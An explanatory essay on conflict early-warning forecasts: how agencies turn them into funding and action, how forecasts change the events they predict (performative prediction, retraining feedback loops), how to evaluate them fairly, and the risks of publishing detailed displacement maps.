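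The EU combines statistical forecasts with diplomatic reporting and intelligence. *The power and limits of data for peace* (2024), from the EU's own security research institute (EUISS), describes this combination as a good example for others, but says the system's weak spot is its lack of mechanisms for sustained preventive action.

The UN Development Programme launched INFORM Warning in June 2026, with experts from the European Commission taking part. It analyses how the risk of different kinds of crisis may change over the next 12 months. At the launch, participants practised using its forecasts to set priorities and allocate resources in advance. Using forecasts this way brings them closer to spending decisions, but people still have to make each decision.

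### Automatic funding for storms, but not for wars

Humanitarian agencies already release some money automatically. In the Philippines, the UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, agreed in advance to act if a forecast put the chance that a typhoon would damage 80,000 houses in a particular area above 50 percent. It has also used preset triggers for floods in Bangladesh and drought in Somalia and Ethiopia.

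In 2022 the OCHA Centre for Humanitarian Data considered whether conflict forecasts could trigger the release of funds in the same way. It found no immediate use for them and advised against relying on models alone, partly because the models were weak at predicting new conflicts and partly because it was unclear what help people would need if a forecast came true.

Predicting those needs may be the harder problem. An agency can estimate how many tents it needs for 80,000 damaged houses. But some attacks kill few people and displace thousands, so it cannot tell from a forecast of 25 deaths how many people will flee or where they will go.

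The review also notes that a model may estimate risk well but do badly when its forecasts are turned into yes-or-no predictions. Automatic funding needs a clear threshold, and the reviewers were unsure how to use a risk estimate without one. Agencies could use the cost-loss rule to set a threshold, which could be far below 50 percent. But the rule requires an estimate of how much harm the money would prevent, and agencies cannot estimate that well until they can predict what people will need.

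OCHA's caution is reasonable for large, automatic payments, but it is a weaker argument against preparing at all, because some preparations are cheap and useful in several kinds of crisis. The review also allows for automatic funding after floods or droughts in countries at war.

### Why warnings go unheeded

False alarms are part of the reason, even when acting on warnings is sensible. If each warning has an 8 percent chance of being right, ten independent warnings have a 43 percent chance of all being false. An official who paid for ten interventions would then have spent a great deal to prevent wars that would not have happened anyway. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, asks its staff to take a "no-regrets attitude" to early action, which could protect them from blame in such cases.

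Warnings can also come too late. Uppsala University's *Agenda, Tuesday 16 June (Stockholm)* includes a session by the early-warning unit of the UN human rights office, which argues that models often detect crises only after escalation has begun. By then, officials may already know of the danger from the news.

Politics can raise the threshold for acting, because the government that pays for prevention usually suffers only a small part of the harm from a foreign war, through refugees, lost trade or the cost of aid. If it counts only a tenth of the harm, the threshold in the first example rises from 4 to 40 percent. A forecast of 10 percent would then justify action for the people in danger but not for the government paying for it.

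Existing lists of priority countries may also omit high-risk countries. The World Bank and the IMF keep a list of fragile and conflict-affected states, but Mueller and colleagues found that 77 percent of the high-risk countries with recent violence were not on it.

The main theme of the Data for Peace conference, held in June 2026, was the gap between warning and action. The conference's *Call for Proposals* (Uppsala University, 2026) describes early warning as "underused and underfunded in peacebuilding". One panel discussed decision-makers' limited trust in forecasts, weak links to policymaking and large cuts to prevention budgets. The conference report, the Center on International Cooperation's *Turning Warnings into Action, and Action into Peace*, treats trust, accountability and political will as conditions for acting on warnings. It also discusses whom early-warning systems serve.

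These views come from people who work on early warning and would benefit from more money for it. An audit could test them by listing every country that crossed a fixed risk threshold, the date officials received the warning and what they did in the following three months. Better models would not help much if most warnings never reached anyone with a budget, but more accurate forecasts might change decisions if officials read the warnings and reasonably judged the risk too low to act on.

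Many warnings also arrive without a plan. EUISS proposes that the EU adopt anticipatory action protocols, and Carr and Dumasy (2026), in *Peace Works*, call for British taskforces to help ministers and embassies anticipate crises. A protocol could use the cost-loss rule to match each level of risk with a response. This example uses invented figures and again assumes that a war does 100 of harm:

| Response | Cost | Share of harm prevented | Threshold |
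|---|---|---|---|
| Update evacuation plans and contact lists | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Store food and medicine nearby | 0.1 | 2% | 5% |
| Send extra staff and begin large-scale aid | 3 | 10% | 30% |

Under such a plan, a rise in the risk of war from 1 to 6 percent would trigger a delivery of supplies, even though war remained unlikely. Officials would have to agree on the costs and benefits and set aside the money before a crisis, when doing so is easier, but they would not have to decide whether they believed war was coming.

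## How forecasts change the events they predict

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast of war can change the chance of the event it predicts if governments, armed groups or aid agencies act on it. A forecast is self-fulfilling if the response makes it more likely to come true, and self-defeating if the response makes it less likely to. In both cases the forecast is harder to judge, because the response has changed the risk that the forecaster estimated.

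### Three ways a forecast can change events

Most forecasters hope that a warning will lead to prevention, for example by prompting a government to send mediators who avert the war. Not every useful response prevents war. Håvard Hegre, in the yearbook of the Barcelona research centre CIDOB (2025), describes anticipatory action as including both steps that prevent armed conflict and steps that reduce its impact on local people. Storing food near a likely front line can save lives but does little to change the number of battle deaths, so it should hardly affect the accuracy of a VIEWS forecast.

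Researchers have good evidence that peacekeeping helps peace last after a war, and governments read forecasts. It is much harder to find a documented case in which a published model forecast led to an intervention that prevented an outbreak of violence, so for now the idea that forecasts prevent violence in this way is a reasonable conjecture.

A warning could also provoke violence. Corrado Scognamillo of the UN Development Programme told The Economist that predictions of unrest, right or wrong, will tempt some regimes to crack down pre-emptively. In *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024), Rostami-Tabar, Greene and colleagues report similar worries from interviews with 21 forecasting experts. Governments might use forecasts to suppress protest or migration in advance, and one expert spoke of the risk of "causing the thing you're predicting to happen".

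Residents might flee a town after seeing it on a risk map, which could make it easier for an armed group to seize. Rebels might attack early if they expected a warning to bring in peacekeepers. GESDA's *Predicting the onset of armed conflict* adds that public forecasts could reveal the level of risk at which outsiders intervene, and an armed group could then keep its violence just below that level.

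All of these are conjectures about conflict forecasts. The closest documented harm in the interviews came from data rather than forecasts. One expert mentioned known cases of people who were persecuted or abducted because of records of their movements. Self-fulfilling forecasts are easier to find in finance. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a study of prediction markets, considers market expectations of interest rates the clearest case.

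A low forecast may also raise the risk of war if it leads donors or peacekeepers to leave a country. This is also conjecture, but medical researchers have described a similar problem. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a patient with severe lung failure whose chance of survival a model puts at 9 percent. The hospital offers a machine that takes over the work of the lungs only to patients with a chance of at least 10 percent, so the patient does not get it and dies. After retraining on such deaths, the model gives the next patient an even lower chance.

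The medical forecast is self-fulfilling, but a forecast that war is unlikely is self-defeating if it leads peacekeepers to leave and war then breaks out. A closer parallel to the patient would be a country that donors abandon because they think war there is inevitable.

### Why a correct forecast can look wrong

Suppose a system correctly forecasts that 100 places each have a 30 percent risk of an outbreak if nobody responds to the forecast. Half of them then receive help that halves the risk. About 15 outbreaks will occur in the 50 places without help and 7.5 in the other 50, or 22.5 in total. Someone who compared this total with the 30 outbreaks in the forecast would wrongly conclude that the system had overstated the risk by a third.

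The observed risk is a weighted average:

observed risk = (1 − h) × risk without action + h × risk with action

Here h is the share of places that receive help. In the example, 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 15% = 22.5%. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes the same effect in medicine. Researchers build a model of patients' risk from data collected before doctors had the model. If doctors then use it to treat high-risk patients successfully, its predictions may no longer be accurate.

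The observed rate alone cannot show whether the help worked. A rate of 22.5 percent would result if the risk without help was 22.5 percent and the help had no effect, or if the risk without help was 45 percent and every place received help that halved it.

Help can also make a system seem worse at ranking places. In the next example, a system correctly identifies 100 places with a 30 percent risk and another 100 with a 10 percent risk. The AUC, the chance that a place with an outbreak had a higher forecast than one without, depends on what happens next in the high-risk places:

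| Response in the high-risk places | Risk there afterwards | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody responds | 30% | 0.66 |
| Help halves the risk | 15% | 0.56 |
| Help cuts the risk by three quarters | 7.5% | 0.46 |
| Aid agencies leave, and the risk rises by half | 45% | 0.72 |

The most successful response to a forecast makes the system look worse than random guessing, while the harmful response gives it the best score. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* reaches the same conclusion about medical models. A model can stay accurate while its use harms patients, and if it gets worse at distinguishing higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones, that may mean patients benefited.

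### How retraining can remove protection

Forecasters regularly retrain their models on new data, which include the effects of earlier warnings. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, give the example of a score that predicts emergency hospital admissions. The score shows that a certain drug raises the risk, so doctors take patients off it and admissions fall. If researchers then fit a new score to the patients' original prescriptions and their later admissions, the drug will look safer than it is.

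The same could happen with failing ceasefires. Assume that a failing ceasefire carries a 30 percent risk of war, that mediators can halve it, and that the UN sends them wherever the forecast is at least 20 percent. If the forecasters retrain their model each time on only the latest outcomes, the results will be:

| Round | Forecast | Mediators | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | Sent | 15% |
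| 2 | 15% | Not sent | 30% |
| 3 | 30% | Sent | 15% |
| 4 | 15% | Not sent | 30% |

The forecast is wrong in every round, and in every second round the mediators stay at home because they succeeded in the previous one. Liley and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, repeated retraining may either settle on scores that predict their own effect or end up alternating between two values, and they consider both outcomes undesirable. They also show that a better method of fitting the model can produce worse results in use, which might lead an organisation to reject an improvement.

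Conflict models change more slowly than in this example because they train on decades of data. If only a tenth of the relevant cases came from places with mediators, the second-round forecast would be 28.5 percent, not 15 percent, and the UN would still send mediators. But the forecast would keep falling as more cases from places with mediators entered the data.

### When a published forecast can still come true

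In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were impossible, because an authoritative forecast would change the economic activity it was meant to predict. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered this in 1954. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, explain their argument using a response function R, which gives the outcome that follows each possible public forecast f. The forecast comes true if:

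f = R(f)

A forecast that equals the risk it produces is called a fixed point. One must exist if the actual risk, R, is a continuous function of the forecast, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the risk. When the forecast is zero, the actual risk can't be lower, and when the forecast is 100 percent, the actual risk can't be higher, so the two must be equal at some forecast from zero to 100 percent.

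For example, the risk of conflict might be 30 percent without action, and publishing a forecast might prompt action that lowers the risk by half the forecast's value. Publishing a forecast of 30 percent would then lower the risk to 15 percent, while publishing 15 percent would lower it only to 22.5 percent. Only a forecast of 20 percent would match the resulting risk, because it would lower the risk by 10 percentage points.

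However, officials often act only when a forecast reaches a threshold, and then R, the risk after a forecast is issued, is not continuous. If any forecast of 15 percent or more triggers help that cuts the risk from 30 to 10 percent, no forecast can be right. A forecast of 15 percent or more is too high because the risk falls to 10 percent, and any lower forecast is too low because the risk stays at 30 percent.

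*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster can get around this problem by choosing at random between forecasts. In the threshold example, the forecaster could publish 14.9 percent for a random quarter of the places, where the risk would be 30 percent, and 15 percent for the rest, where it would be 10 percent. The average risk would then be 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 10% = 15%, which almost exactly matches the forecasts.

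This would be a terrible policy because it would deny help to a quarter of the places to make the forecasts look accurate. Publishing 15 percent everywhere would lead to about 10 outbreaks per 100 places instead of 15. The forecasts would be five percentage points too high, but fewer people would die.

### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, extended the fixed-point idea to machine learning. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. A model can then be good in either of two senses:

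- **Performatively stable:** on the data that result from using the model, no other model would have a lower average error. Retraining would therefore leave it unchanged.
- **Performatively optimal:** the model has the lowest possible average error when each model is scored on the data that would result from using that model.

A forecaster can check stability with the available data, but checking optimality requires knowing how people would have responded to other forecasts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data a stable model produces never contradict it.

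Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model under three conditions:

1. The error measure is strongly convex. It curves upward everywhere by at least an amount γ, so each dataset has one clear best model.
2. The error measure is smooth. Its slope changes by at most β for each unit of change in the data or the model.
3. People's response is limited. Changing the model by one unit shifts the data by at most ε, and ε is less than γ ÷ β.

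If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. For a single probability scored with the Brier score, γ and β are both 2, so ε must be below 1. This means that raising the forecast by one percentage point must change the risk by less than one percentage point.

In the example with a self-consistent forecast of 20 percent, each extra point in the forecast lowers the risk by half a point. If the forecaster starts at 30 percent and then always publishes the last observed risk, the forecasts will be 30, 15, 22.5, 18.75 and 20.6 percent, getting closer to 20 each time. If the response is stronger, such as a risk of 0.50 minus 1.5 times the forecast, 20 percent is still self-consistent, but retraining this way moves the forecasts away from it. A forecaster who starts at 22 percent will publish 17, then 24.5, then about 13 percent, and will eventually alternate between zero and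 50 percent.

A stable forecast need not have the best score. These are the results of three forecasts when the risk is 0.30 minus half the forecast:

| Published forecast | Actual risk | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.160 |
| 27.5% | 16.25% | 0.149 |
| 30% | 15% | 0.150 |

The forecast of 27.5 percent is 11 points too high, yet it scores better than any other. It provokes a stronger response, which makes outbreaks rarer, and Brier scores are usually lower, meaning better, for rarer events. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. Here steering also prevents wars, but it would stop working once officials noticed the exaggeration and began to discount the warnings.

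Forecasters could also steer events in the wrong direction. In an example from Perdomo, the probability of an event is always one percentage point away from the forecast, on the side nearer 50 percent. A forecaster who mixes forecasts of 50 percent with slightly higher ones is almost perfectly calibrated but has a Brier score of about 0.25, the same as for forecasting a coin toss. Always forecasting zero or always forecasting 100 percent lowers the score to 0.01. If the event were war, always forecasting zero would make peace almost certain and always forecasting 100 percent would make war almost certain, but both would get the same excellent score. Forecasters who can influence events therefore need some goal besides accuracy.

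Later studies have relaxed the conditions for stability. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that retraining can remain stable under a stronger response if the forecasts affect only part of the data. If half the data are unaffected, the limit on ε doubles. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) removes the limit for a large class of algorithms that update after each new outcome. These algorithms produce a stable mixture, in which the forecaster picks at random from all the models used so far.

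These algorithms may need a very large number of updates. A conflict system that updates monthly would take 83 years to produce 1,000 versions, and people would be very unlikely to respond to its forecasts in the same way for that long. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) tries to reduce the number of updates needed.

### Whether the effect is large enough to matter

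Conflict forecasts may rarely prompt anyone to act, which would limit their effect on the events they predict. Governments mostly use them to decide which countries to watch, and the UN's humanitarian office found no immediate use for them as automatic triggers for funding. If one warning in 20 led to extra action, and that action prevented a quarter of the outbreaks that would otherwise have followed, a 30 percent risk would fall only to 29.6 percent. Detecting a difference that small would take more than 100,000 warnings.

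The objection is convincing for today's accuracy records. VIEWS and Conflictforecast.org have much larger errors from other sources, and their developers have little reason to correct past scores for the effects of publication.

But protection affects the data even if nobody reads the forecasts. Peacekeepers and mediators have gone to dangerous places for decades, so a model trained on those years estimates the risk of conflict given the usual amount of help. If help halves a 30 percent risk and 80 percent of such places have received it, the model will forecast an average risk of 18 percent. If budget cuts then reduce the share receiving help to 20 percent, the actual average will rise to 27 percent while the forecast stays at 18. This is a practical concern, since experts at the 2026 Data for Peace conference discussed large cuts to prevention budgets.

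To measure the effect of forecasts, researchers would have to compare outcomes with and without a forecasting system. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) calls the difference the deployment effect and points out that the standard theory of performative prediction leaves it out.

Researchers could estimate the deployment effect in two steps. They would first test whether forecasts change what officials do. A ministry could prepare 125 country briefings, include the model's forecast in a random half of them, and record what officials did over the next three months. If the forecast raised the share of briefings that led to action from 10 to 30 percent, this trial would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase.

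The second step is to multiply this increase by the share of outbreaks that such action prevents. If that share is a quarter, the forecasts reduce a 30 percent risk to 28.5 percent. The evidence for the share is weak, but the first step alone would show whether the objection is right.

### Separate forecasts with and without action

The simplest remedy is to publish two forecasts, one assuming that nobody acts and one assuming that somebody does. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends such conditional forecasts because they resolve a dilemma for people who issue warnings. A single forecast that allows for the expected response may look reassuring and weaken that response, while one that ignores it will probably be too high.

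For the 100 places in the earlier example, the forecaster could publish a 30 percent risk without help, a 15 percent risk with help, and a 50 percent chance that help will arrive. Together these give an overall risk of 22.5 percent, which matches the outcome. Officials also need the first two numbers to decide whether acting is worthwhile.

Scoring the forecasts requires a record of who intervened, where and when. Ideally it would also show what officials had planned before they saw the forecast. Such records will always be incomplete, because some mediation works only if it stays secret.

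Even a complete record can mislead if help goes to the most dangerous places. Suppose that half of the 100 places have a 40 percent risk and the other half 20 percent, and that local diplomats know which are which but the model's forecasts don't distinguish them. The diplomats send help to the more dangerous half and cut the risk there to 20 percent. Ten outbreaks then occur in each half. Comparing the two halves suggests that the help achieved nothing, although it prevented ten outbreaks.

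### Fair comparisons

Researchers can estimate how help prompted by a forecast affects violence by comparing places just above and just below an alert threshold. If help goes to every district with a forecast of at least 20 percent, districts at 19.8 and 20.2 percent should be very similar, except that only those at 20.2 percent receive it. A difference in later violence would be good evidence of the help's effect.

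The comparison works only if officials follow the threshold and nobody adjusts a forecast to push a district over it. It also requires many cases close to the threshold. There are too few countries for this, but the districts in a violent region might provide enough cases.

Random assignment is more reliable. Liley and colleagues discuss keeping a hold-out set, a group for whom nobody acts on the model's score, so that researchers can retrain the model on data unaffected by its warnings. Leaving people unprotected from war for this purpose would be hard to defend. But if an agency can afford to help only half of 240 eligible districts, it could choose them by lottery without reducing total help. With 120 districts in each group, the agency would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in risk from 30 to 15 percent.

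A lottery can also give misleading results, because armed groups might move from protected districts to unprotected ones, making the help look more effective than it was. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) also cautions that using a hold-out set still requires assumptions, such as that the underlying risks are not changing. It strongly recommends deciding how to update a model before anyone starts using it. For conflict forecasters, that would mean agreeing on the lottery and what records to keep before issuing the first warning.

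Sealing a forecast is a cheaper way to keep it from affecting the outcome. The forecaster deposits a dated copy with a third party, who opens it only after the outcome is known, so nobody can react to it beforehand. Other efforts to prevent violence can still affect the outcome, so this method tests forecasts of what will happen under normal policies, not of what would happen if nobody acted.

Sealing a forecast also withholds a warning, which would be indefensible if the forecaster had good reason to expect a massacre. Sealing is best suited to experimental models that run alongside a public system, where secrecy deprives nobody of a warning they would otherwise have had.

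### Limits on publication

Some forecasters publish less detail to reduce the risk of misuse. On 1 April 2026 the International Organization for Migration (IOM), a UN body, published a forecast that conflict, drought or flooding would displace 304,362 people in Somalia over three months. The Economist reports that IOM released the forecast with less geographic detail, and links this to the risk of drawing unwelcome attention to newly vulnerable people.

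IOM could have been more precise. Its *Movement Projections Overview* (2024) describes an earlier method that related displacement in each Somali district to local conditions, using seasonal climate forecasts and the number of conflict events predicted by ACLED's CAST.

A detailed map could help an armed group as well as an aid agency. Rostami-Tabar and colleagues describe a scenario in which hostile forces use a displacement forecast to attack the places where families are expected to gather. The scenario is hypothetical, but the harm would be severe, and a less detailed public map has few drawbacks if aid agencies can still get the details privately. The case for withholding details is weaker when the main danger comes from a government that already has informants in every district.

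Restricting access can keep a forecast from residents of a threatened district, who might want the warning more than anyone, and from local charities that may not be on the list of approved users. Independent researchers also cannot check whether the forecast identified the right districts. A national total could be almost exactly right even if the forecast put most of the displacement in the wrong ones.

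IOM could let outsiders check the forecasts by releasing the district figures after the forecast period, once the figures could no longer help anyone plan an attack. The delay might need to be longer than three months, because displaced families often stay in the same camps and an old map could still show where to find them.
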